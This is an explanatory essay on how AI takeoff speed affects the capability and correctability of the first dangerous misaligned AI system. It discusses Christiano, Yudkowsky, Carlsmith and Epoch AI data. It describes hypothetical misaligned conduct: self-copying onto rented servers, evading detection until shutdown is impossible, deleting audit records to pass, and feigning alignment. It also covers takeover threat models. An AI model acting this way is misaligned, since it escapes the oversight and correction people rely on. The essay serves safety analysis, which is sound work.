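# How takeoff speed determines the capability of the first dangerous AI system

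## What "takeoff speed" and "first dangerous system" mean

Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Researchers have argued about takeoff speed for decades, largely because of its implications for safety. The first dangerous system would be the first AI system with both the wrong goals and enough ability to do serious damage, and takeoff speed affects how capable that system would be.

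Two scenarios show the range. In the first, a company runs an AI agent that manages other firms' computer networks. The agent learned a goal in training that nobody intended, and it begins copying itself onto rented servers and moving money to pay for them. It is about as good at this as a competent criminal gang. A bank flags the payments, and investigators spend several expensive weeks tracking down the copies while hospitals and payment systems go offline. Afterwards the developer works out what went wrong, and its competitors check their own models for the same fault.

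In the other scenario, the agent has the same unintended aim but is far more capable. It can predict which actions people would notice, so it avoids them. It passes its tests, customers give it control of more of their systems, and people first notice a problem when they can no longer switch it off.

### The first dangerous system

A misaligned system is an AI that pursues ends its developers did not intend and would not accept. Many misaligned systems would be no more than a nuisance. The serious worry is systems that seek power to achieve their ends. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), an analysis written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains how that kind of failure differs from an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable system trying to keep its power would also work against the people trying to fix the problem.

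The danger threshold is the capability above which a misaligned system could do serious, large-scale harm. There is no agreed figure for it. Carlsmith defines "high-impact" misbehaviour as causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, which gives a rough sense of the scale, but this counts the damage from all misaligned systems together and so isn't a threshold for any single one. It is also well below AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control that people can no longer reverse. Carlsmith treats the trillion-dollar damage and the permanent disempowerment of humanity as separate premises, which makes sense because an agent that rents servers and shuts down hospitals is dangerous even if it is nowhere near able to take over.

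The threshold also depends on the world around the system. Better network security would raise it and giving AI control of more infrastructure would lower it, so it can move during takeoff. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* similarly argues that the date at which AI systems could seize control if they coordinated depends partly on how good human institutions are at fighting a rogue AI.

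The first dangerous system is the first misaligned system above the danger threshold, and its overshoot is how far it exceeds that threshold. A well-aligned system may pass the threshold earlier, but it does not count as dangerous. So if developers' safety methods worked on systems just above the threshold and failed only on much stronger ones, the first dangerous system would have a large overshoot even though AI had advanced in small steps throughout.

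A system is correctable if people can detect it, stop it and repair the fault before the harm is permanent. Carlsmith uses "correction" more narrowly, to mean noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from getting any. In Carlsmith's easy case, a laboratory sees its model trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and can shut it down, while in the hard case, a model has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world and may be very difficult to eradicate. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to be easier to correct, and also more likely to misbehave where somebody will catch them, because they are worse at anticipating correction.

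The response lag is the time from when an AI system crosses the danger threshold to when people have noticed and acted. If AI capability climbs steeply during the lag, people may face a system much stronger than the one that first crossed the threshold.

### What "takeoff speed" runs together

Carlsmith describes takeoff as the transition from some level of frontier capability, A, to a much higher and riskier level, B, and separates five things that people tend to have in mind when they picture a dramatic version of it:

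- a fast takeoff, where getting from A to B takes very little time;
- a discontinuous takeoff, where getting from A to B goes much faster than an extrapolation of past progress would have predicted;
- a concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor or group (possibly the misaligned system itself) with much more powerful AI than anyone else;
- an intelligence explosion, where AI speeds up the development of AI and the feedback produces explosive growth, at least for a while;
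- recursive self-improvement, where one particular system improves itself, then uses the improved abilities to do so again.

Speed and discontinuity describe the shape of the capability curve, while concentration describes who holds the resulting capability. Concentration matters for correction because a lone leader faces no rival AI strong enough to check it. An intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement could make the curve steep, but neither guarantees it, because the feedback can also weaken.

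Any of these can occur without some of the others. Carlsmith's example of a fast takeoff with no feedback loop is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has far more computing power than the first capable program needs, so people can run that program at enormous scale as soon as they have it. Carlsmith also thinks that misaligned AI could pose a serious risk with none of the five present, and the analysis assumes none of them.

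Calendar time and step size bear most directly on overshoot, so they need more precise definitions. Here, a fast takeoff means one that takes days to months, whether or not it comes in jumps. This range is wider than Bostrom's. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports that he defines a fast takeoff as taking minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

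In a continuous takeoff, each system is only a little more capable than the one before, however long the takeoff lasts. A discontinuous takeoff contains at least one jump in capability far larger than the earlier trend would predict. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work). For example, a single advance that delivers ten years' worth of progress is a ten-year discontinuity.

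The count depends on which trend one extends, and AI Impacts leaves that to judgment. For example, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that a single accelerating curve, a hyperbola, fits world output over the last 10,000 years, so one could call the history continuous. On a scale of millennia, though, the Industrial Revolution looks sudden. The post calls such curves "continuous, but fast".

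An AI takeoff could also be both continuous and fast. A commenter under the *"Slow" takeoff* post imagines that developers can reach superintelligence simply by training ever larger models, using about 10^34 computing operations. The first AI able to transform the economy might need 3 × 10^33, a bit less than a third as much. Developers could build any number of models in between, each slightly larger and better than the last, without a jump. The commenter puts the two systems a year apart. If the computing power behind the largest training runs were growing tenfold a year, the gap would close in about six months, and a response lag of half a year would last as long as the takeoff itself.

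### From Good to the 2021 dialogue

The argument about takeoff speed is older than most of the terms used in it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson expected something gradual, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question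 and his three speed bands to a much wider readership. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, then took up the gradualist side. His essay of 24 February 2018 contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy. Yudkowsky went through that essay passage by passage on 14 September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November (MIRI, 2021).

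### Christiano's economic definition

To make the disagreement checkable, Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. Neither a four-year doubling, which needs about 19% a year, nor a one-year doubling, which needs 100%, has happened yet. Christiano therefore claims that the economy will spend years growing at a rate with no modern precedent before it grows even faster.

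Economic output was a reasonable measure of takeoff speed. Christiano expected an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one to bring almost as much growth and military power. If so, growth figures would track the capabilities that matter for safety. Governments also publish these figures.

The word "slow" has become misleading. Christiano titled one section of the essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because in a slow takeoff AI has a large effect on the world sooner, well before superintelligence arrives. At the start of the Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) transcript, Yudkowsky calls this phrasing disingenuous, since people who hold the slow view usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. Part of the disagreement is about where to start counting, since the effects Christiano describes come early relative to superintelligence but late relative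 to 2021.

Readers who met the word without the essay took it to mean a long wait. The *"Slow" takeoff* post describes years of people talking past each other for this reason, and tentatively suggests that a continuous takeoff would on average be the *quicker* kind in calendar time, because AI would be feeding into AI research all the way along. In a discontinuous one, nobody puts AI to serious work on AI until near the end. Someone in the comments recalls Christiano comparing his slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed. If that revolution took 150 years, the AI version takes eighteen months. (Another commenter thinks he had something more like five to ten years in mind.)

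In Tom Davidson's later model of takeoff, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, likewise calls "slow" a misnomer for this and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is very steep.

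The output measure also has problems. In the 2021 transcript, Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, so the statistics would never show a boom. This is partly because regulation limits how much AI can add to output. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and approval takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing. A misaligned system doesn't need approval to do harm. Even if his forecast is wrong, the ability to do large-scale harm is different from the ability to raise world output, and the two may show their effects years apart.

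Total economic output can also hide steady growth in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years and remain too small to move the total until just before it dominates. A reply beneath the post, apparently Christiano's own, works through the simplest case, in which AI work substitutes perfectly for human work and total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI and human output are each 1 unit, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 of a unit to 1, which raised the total from about 1.01 to 2. A little human growth makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff just counts as slow.

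If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy has grown by about 12% over the four years before that, so this takeoff counts as fast. In both cases AI output grows exponentially at a constant rate, with no jumps, so the economic test measures the growth rate and not continuity.

The reply also raises the probability of a fast takeoff, by the 2018 definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. It adds that nearly all of this probability lies in worlds close to the boundary, where a small change in growth rates would change the classification. It also concedes that the classification may depend on how one values AI's work on AI research relative to other mental work. The takeoff would be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others.

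It therefore seems better to measure capability directly when asking how capable the first dangerous system will be. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, likewise treats the speed of capability gain and the speed of society's transformation as separate points of dispute.

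Capability measures are also vague. One commenter under the *"Slow" takeoff* post would measure the time from AI that triples effective research labour to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. Another cares most about the time between senior government officials realising what is coming and the arrival of AI systems that could take over if they wanted to, because governments could still take unprecedented action in that period. The second commenter admits that both ends of the period are fuzzy and that its length depends on who is in government at the time.

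## How pace and step size set the first dangerous system's capability

Given a direct measure of capability, the link between takeoff speed and the first dangerous system's capability is mostly arithmetic. We can place every AI system on one scale, where a higher number means a more capable system, and call the danger threshold D. Developers build systems one after another, each more capable than the last by some step, s. We assume for now that every system is misaligned, so the first one above D is the first dangerous one.

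The last system before the crossing has a capability of D or lower, and the next one is s higher, so the first dangerous system's capability lies between D and D + s. For example, if D is 100 and the systems score 92, 95, 98 and 101, the first dangerous one has an overshoot of 1. If the developer instead goes straight from 98 to 140, the overshoot is 40.

Only the step that crosses D affects how far above D the first dangerous system is. A leap from 40 to 80 might be the biggest event in the field's history, but the next systems could still approach 100 in small steps.

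### Why large steps do most of the crossing

Nobody knows where D is, so we can average over the places it could be. If all steps are the same size, D is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, and the average overshoot is half a step.

Uneven steps increase the average amount by which the first dangerous system exceeds D, because a large step covers more of the scale than a small one and D is more likely to fall inside it. Similarly, someone who reaches a bus stop at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, so their average wait is more than half the average gap.

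To get the average overshoot, start with how much of the scale each size of step covers. Over a long run, steps of size s cover a share equal to their frequency times s, divided by the average step. When D falls inside one of them, it is on average halfway along, which leaves an overshoot of s/2. Multiplying the share by s/2 and adding up over all the sizes gives

average overshoot = E[s²] / (2E[s])

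where E[s] is the average step and E[s²] is the average of the squared steps. This is a standard result in renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with events separated by random gaps.

Suppose nine steps in ten have size 1 and one in ten has size 11. Ten typical steps cover 20 units, so the average step is 2. The large step covers 11 of those 20 units, so it crosses the threshold 55% of the time. The average squared step is (9 × 1 + 121) / 10 = 13, and the average overshoot is 13 / 4 = 3.25. If every step were 2, capability would rise just as far over ten steps, but the average overshoot would be 1.

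The overshoot averages 3.25 units overall, but only half a unit when a small step crosses the threshold and 5.5 when the large step does. The overshoot has a 30% chance of exceeding 5, which would be impossible with equal steps of 2.

The formula assumes that step sizes are independent of one another and that the threshold is many steps away, at no special place in the sequence. If the threshold is close, the average can be higher, though never more than twice the formula's figure (6.5 in the example). Independence is the shakier assumption. If AI speeds up AI research, later steps may tend to be larger than earlier ones, so past steps would be a poor guide to the one that crosses D. A developer could also take smaller steps as it approached a level that worried it.

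The size of a step also depends on which systems get a chance to act. Training a model produces intermediate versions, and a developer that uses and tests several of them takes smaller steps than one that waits for the finished model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The early internal version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that partner organisations received in April 2026 was much stronger. Somebody comparing only the April version with GPT-5.5 would see one large step, even though Anthropic had an intermediate system to study.

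### How far AI gets during the response lag

The size of each step is the pace of progress multiplied by the time between systems. If capability rises by 15 points a year and developers release a system every month, each step is 1.25 points and the average overshoot is about 0.6. If they release one a year, each step is 15 points and the average overshoot is 7.5. Doubling the pace without changing the release schedule doubles both the step and the average overshoot.

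Very frequent releases would shrink the overshoot at the crossing almost to nothing, but they wouldn't stop the frontier (the most capable AI in existence) from rising while people worked out what had happened. By the time they act, the frontier stands at about

D + pace × response lag

and a large jump at the crossing would come on top of that. The system that first crossed D may not have changed at all. The trouble is that its developer, or the system itself, may by then have built stronger ones with the same fault.

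The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a feel for the amounts involved. The ECI is Epoch AI's single score per model, combined from many benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rounding that to 15, and guessing a response lag of three months:

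| Pace of progress | Rise during a three-month lag | A similar gap between past models |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 3.75 points | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro (3.5 points, December 2025 to March 2026) |
| 30 points a year | 7.5 points | o1 to GPT-5 (7.3 points, December 2024 to August 2025) |
| 150 points a year | 37.5 points | GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 (36.3 points, March 2023 to June 2026) |

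For comparison, about 41 points separate GPT-4 from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. If progress were ten times faster than it is now, people who took three months to respond would be in roughly the same position as someone who finished dealing with GPT-4 when Astra was already running.

These figures are only illustrative, because the ECI doesn't measure danger and has no known danger threshold. Equal gains on the index also needn't mean equal gains in anything else. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. If 5 points always matched a doubling, a gain of 3.75 points would multiply the time horizon by 1.7, 7.5 points by 2.8, and 37.5 points by about 180. That relationship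 may well not hold over a range as long as 37.5 points.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro is 156.1 to 161.2, wider than the 3.75-point rise in the slowest case. Even if people agreed on a threshold on the index, it would be hard to tell at the time whether a model had crossed it.

The rise in capability before people respond equals the pace of progress multiplied by the lag, so a quicker response can offset faster progress. At 150 points a year, people would have to act within about nine days to hold the rise to 3.75 points. They would also have to notice that the pace had changed. If it climbed steadily from 15 to 150 points a year over the three months, the frontier would rise by about 20.6 points, while anyone extrapolating from the pace on the day of the crossing would have expected 3.75.

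Takeoff speed may also affect the lag. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo, a forecaster behind the scenario *AI 2027*, holds the arrival of superintelligence fixed at 1 January 2029 and varies when AI first becomes an autonomous, superhuman programmer. If that happens only two months earlier, the president might not know that AI had automated the company's research until superintelligence already existed. Kokotajlo thinks it's possible that even the company wouldn't know. If it happens several years earlier, people can see the trends start to change and discuss them, whistleblowers may come forward, and several companies may reach similar levels of capability.

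Kokotajlo's best guess is that the whole passage would take about a year, though he thinks it could go five times faster. At that speed it would take around ten weeks, so a three-month response would come after it was over.

### A threshold that moves

So far D has been constant, but AI can help defenders raise it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find weaknesses in it before attackers did. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May.

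Epoch is cautious about how much credit to give the model, because the programme also provided up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. This hardly matters for the threshold, because a misaligned system can't use a flaw that has been fixed, whichever model found it.

If defences raise D while the frontier rises, the gap between them grows at the difference between the two rates. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year and defensive work raises D by 5 points a year. After a three-month lag, the gap is 2.5 points, compared with 3.75 without the defensive work. If the frontier gains 150 points a year, the same work only reduces the gap from 37.5 points to 36.25. Defenders would need to speed up their work roughly in step with AI, but some of it, such as getting a hospital to install an update, depends on how quickly people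 and institutions act.

AI that raises D can also bring the frontier closer to it. OpenAI reports that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best model at such work. OpenAI says the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws can help defenders patch them, but also calls for stronger safeguards. D could therefore rise or fall depending on who gets the ability first and how long they have it to themselves.

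Company thresholds like this one are the closest thing in use to a marked D, but they concern what anyone, including a criminal, could do with a model, whereas D concerns what a misaligned system could do in pursuit of its own ends. Even company thresholds are hard to set precisely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an AI industry body, describes as challenging both setting thresholds for advanced cyber risks and evaluating models against them. If experts could place D only within a 10-point range and systems came 3 points apart, any of four or five consecutive systems might be the first above it.

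### Uneven skills

The assumption of a single scale is harder to fix. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff also makes it, as Astral Codex Ten explains. The model ranks every AI by "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training after adjusting for better software, and assumes that more of it means more intelligence. Davidson estimates that going from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them would take between one and nine factors of ten more effective compute, most likely around four. If each new system used ten times the effective compute of the last, developers would cross a gap of four factors of ten in four steps, with systems to study along the way, but a gap of one factor of ten in a single step. So even if compute grows regularly, the size of the steps in ability is very uncertain. A much better way to build AI could invalidate the ranking altogether.

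The ECI has a related weakness. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so a model built only for hacking could be dangerous and still have an unremarkable score.

Epoch therefore also produces scores for particular fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* documentation explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so the Cyber ECI adds 34. Epoch adjusts each field's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether hacking has improved faster than mathematics over the long run, but they can show a sudden jump in one field. On an earlier version of the Cyber ECI, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

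Hacking involves more than one skill. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, a method of taking advantage of it. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits but finds the evidence on finding weaknesses less clear. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, tried the model, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

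Uneven skills can make the first dangerous system stronger than its step size would suggest. If an attack needs a score of 100 in both discovery and exploitation, a system with 98 in discovery and 140 in exploitation can't carry it out alone. A next system that is only 3 points better at each scores 101 and 143, which makes it the first dangerous one. It exceeds the exploitation requirement by 43 points, even though developers took a small step. If the last skill to arrive were something like long-term planning, the first dangerous system might already be far better than people at most of the other skills it needed.

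Conversely, one skill may be enough to do serious damage, and a system may become good enough at it while still poor at everything else. A system that is brilliant at hacking but bad at predicting what people will notice would be dangerous but probably fairly easy to catch. A single capability score can't distinguish this system from the one that lacked only planning, even though the two would call for very different responses.

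The unevenness has persisted in very capable models. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter's account of early use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, calls the model "almost" AGI, in the limited sense of matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. From a single prompt, Fable worked out how to control a tiny light-up keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It still falls well behind people in important areas, but simple errors no longer explain the gaps, which are now harder to describe, according to the newsletter. If that is right, it will be harder to tell which missing skill is keeping a system below the danger threshold, or how close developers are to supplying it.

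### Whether the system is misaligned at all

Pace and step size don't determine whether a system has the wrong goals, or whether a misaligned system would act as soon as it could. The arithmetic so far has assumed that every system is misaligned, which gives the lowest possible overshoot because no aligned system comes before the first misaligned one.

Suppose instead that each system above D has a probability q of being misaligned, independently of the others. On average, 1/q − 1 aligned systems will pass the threshold before the first misaligned one, and each adds another step. The average overshoot becomes

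E[s²] / (2E[s]) + (1/q − 1) × E[s]

With equal steps of 2 and a one in five chance of misalignment, an average of four aligned systems come before the first misaligned one, and the overshoot rises from 1 to 9. With the uneven steps of 1 and 11, it rises from 3.25 to 11.25. Uneven steps still add 2.25 units, but most of the overshoot now arises because the safety methods worked for a while. That could be good news, since people would have had several capable, aligned systems to help them prepare, and that work might have raised D.

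Independence is doubtful here too, because successive systems from one developer share much of their training and may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the average chance of misalignment per system is the same as before, but there is a one in five chance that every system is misaligned, which brings the average overshoot back to 1 with equal steps, and a four in five chance that no dangerous system ever appears.

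A faster takeoff could indirectly raise the chance of misalignment by leaving less time for safety research, but a slow one wouldn't guarantee alignment. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Kokotajlo says superintelligent systems would probably only be pretending to share their developers' goals, and his main reason has little to do with speed. Developers judge an AI largely by its behaviour, and both an AI with the intended goals and one playing along to achieve something else would behave well.

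## The case that the first dangerous system will be modest and correctable

If developers can't tell from an AI's behaviour whether it shares their goals, a lot depends on how much harm the first dangerous system can do. People who expect gradual progress think the harm will probably be limited. They expect developers to have already built and used something nearly as capable, so the system will be only slightly past the point where AI becomes dangerous, and people will have a fair chance of stopping it and learning from it. Paul Christiano has made many of the arguments for this view, although he doesn't think gradual progress makes the outcome safe.

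### Why a weaker system should come first

Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion to the 2018 essay, gives the basic case: a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a worse version of AGI would have almost as big an impact.

Both claims matter for overshoot. If weaker versions come first, the steps in capability between systems stay small. If those versions are also useful, somebody will use them, and any bad goals they have could become visible. If they were nearly useless, they might never leave the lab, and the first system to act in the world could be well above the danger threshold.

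Investors have a reason to fund systems of intermediate capability. In the 2018 essay, Christiano imagines somebody raising enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, because its owner would earn absurd profits for those six months. This assumes that half the money buys a good part of the capability, and that investors can see what they would be buying. The argument is less convincing for a method that hardly anybody believes in until it works.

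Christiano thinks the basic argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thinks there were strong arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to be discontinuous. He writes that similarly strong arguments about AI would largely persuade him, but he hasn't found any.

Several of the arguments he rejects concern what happens once AI gains an ability that would make it much more powerful. He usually replies that AI will have a weak form of that ability first. For example, some AI will be mediocre at improving AI before any is great at it. Similarly, current AI spreads slowly through the economy and powerful AI may spread quickly, but AI of intermediate power should spread at an intermediate speed.

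He makes a similar argument about "universality", the ability to keep learning until you can master almost anything. If universality is very valuable, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so it will appear while AI is still weak in other respects. In 2018 he suspected that people could already build a universal AI if they tried, and that they hadn't because it would be too slow to be worth having.

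### Why evolution may be a poor guide

Christiano considers the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. Human brains are built much like those of other apes, but only humans build spaceships. If the AI just below human level were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the next step up could have enormous effects.

He answers that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing tools or accumulating knowledge over generations, so natural selection could leave simple improvements in those abilities unmade for millions of years. The traits evolution selects for change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. AI developers select for usefulness, so they should find the simple improvements early, and the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than an actual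 one.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has never set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, which an outsider might see as a sudden leap in the company's capability. But a company that cared about profit would have hired salespeople years earlier.

Christiano also argues that the more plausible his explanation was before we considered the human case, the less we can learn from that case about intelligence in general. Suppose we start by giving a 30% chance to his explanation, 20% to the view that intelligence by its nature comes in leaps, and 50% to views on which ability would have increased gradually from apes to scientists. The human leap counts against the gradual views and fits the other two about equally well. Even if we rule out the gradual views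 altogether, the chance that intelligence by its nature comes in leaps only rises from 20% to 40%.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later forum post, calls this the "changing selection pressures argument", says it is disappointing that such an influential argument has received so little engagement, and explores its uncertainties. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope addresses a related use of the analogy. Evolution is a slow process that built a much faster one, human learning, and some people expect AI training to build an inner learner that outpaces it in the same way. Pope denies that human evolution is evidence for this. Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that the human case shows what kinds of design are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

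Christiano's argument weakens the analogy, but it only gives us reason to expect smooth progress in the abilities that developers are trying to improve. They try to make AI better at writing software, answering questions and doing research, not at escaping their control. That ability may improve along with the useful ones, but it could also lie idle and then appear suddenly, much as science did in apes. So the argument supports small steps in usefulness more strongly than small steps in danger.

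### What weaker systems do first

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) is a reply to Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's scenarios feature an AI that can easily build nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) and overpower humanity after a single failure. Christiano accepts that this would happen if somebody were magically handed such an AI and failed to align it. He thinks it very unlikely in practice, because by the time such an AI exists, other AI systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

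The first of those outcomes is hardly reassuring, and "modest" here only means modest compared with what AI will eventually be able to do. But a less capable system has to get past people, and past whatever earlier AI has helped people build. In the short 2018 piece, Christiano says that even the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world of 2018. Its owner wouldn't have that advantage in the world that actually produced it, because others would have similar systems.

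A commenter on the 2022 post argues that catastrophe stories often feature an AI vastly smarter than it needs to be, when they should feature the first AI powerful enough to attempt a permanent takeover. A writer could fix such a story by making the AI weaker, or by assuming that developers had successfully aligned every system up to its level, so people would have aligned AI of nearly equal ability on their side. The commenter finds both versions less frightening than the original.

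The first AI to attack could also be very capable if a misaligned AI became strong enough to do harm and then waited. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky relies too much on AI that hides its abilities by avoiding impressive work. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its results, selects against any system that holds back. An AI able to design nanotechnology should therefore come after others that did something slightly less impressive.

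This is a good reason to expect people to know roughly how capable their systems are, at least on tasks they train for and can score. It is a weaker reason to expect them to know the systems' goals. A misaligned AI could do excellent research and hide none of its ability while waiting for a better moment to act.

Christiano also expects developers to train the AI that first transforms the economy on small tasks where they quickly learn whether it succeeded, and then to combine those skills in large projects that at first involve many people. AI systems would improve AI in the same way, doing research much as people do and gradually getting better at it. People could notice something wrong at many points in such a project, although at fewer points as fewer people are involved.

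He thinks such systems could have a huge effect simply because they are fast and cheap, even if they remain worse than people in important ways. He originally wrote that they would also make human contributions to alignment research obsolete before they had superhuman understanding of much of the world. After a commenter objected that this was a high bar, he agreed he had been wrong and retracted the claim. He still expected the systems to contribute a lot compared with people, while leaving plenty of room for people to contribute.

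### From a modest system to a correctable one

A small overshoot is only useful if people notice failures while they are still small, find the cause, try repairs, and keep up with AI as it improves.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told AI Impacts in August 2019 that his most important reason for optimism was that gradual development would let people correct AI systems while they were running (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*). He expected AI to fail in "not extinction-level ways" first, and people to learn from those failures (AI Impacts, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). He gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future.

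Shah's argument relies on a claim about researchers as well as one about AI, because he expects them to fix the cause of a problem and not just work around it. Suppose an accounting agent deletes records that would make it fail an audit. Its developer could block access to those records and have the agent running again by the afternoon, but the agent would still prioritize passing audits over keeping honest accounts. A proper repair means finding out how training produced that priority and checking whether it affects the agent's behavior elsewhere. The quick fix takes less work, but it also stops the deletions that alerted the developer to the problem.

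*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports that Shah also expected AI systems to become easier to interpret as they became more powerful. If he is right, developers would have a better chance of finding the cause of a failure. Finding it would be harder if an agent learned to hide its reasons as it improved.

Christiano thinks people can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before the first critical try, meaning the first time that failure would be irreversible. The usual objection is that the failure that matters most comes too late to learn from. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures. They can also set standards for understanding a model's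 internal workings and test whether they meet them. They can even study in advance an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers.

Christiano finds breeding a better comparison than natural selection for what training can achieve, because developers deliberately shape an AI as breeders shape an animal. If people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks the results would quite likely hold across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme, he finds it plausible that it would break down only far beyond current human abilities. By this analogy, training could still mostly work on a first dangerous system near human level. Christiano himself says the analogy is tentative, and a commenter who agreed with almost everything else in the post was pretty uncertain what such a programme would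 produce.

Other AI systems can also help with alignment research. Christiano expects AI to suggest research ideas, find problems with them and propose improvements well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time it can double that pace, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Suppose that at today's pace people would reach the danger threshold in ten years, after ten years of alignment work. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, they would reach it in five years with the equivalent of ten years of alignment work. If AI doubled only the speed of capabilities research, they would reach it with five years of alignment work.

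People would also need to judge whether the help was any good. Christiano argues that in almost every field of research it is much easier to check a result than to produce it, so people could use proposals from an AI they didn't fully trust. He also expects AI to be better at research than at manipulating people if developers train it and design its tools for research. Besides doing research, aligned AI could convincingly demonstrate the danger of misaligned AI and take up the profitable opportunities that a misaligned system would otherwise have used to grow.

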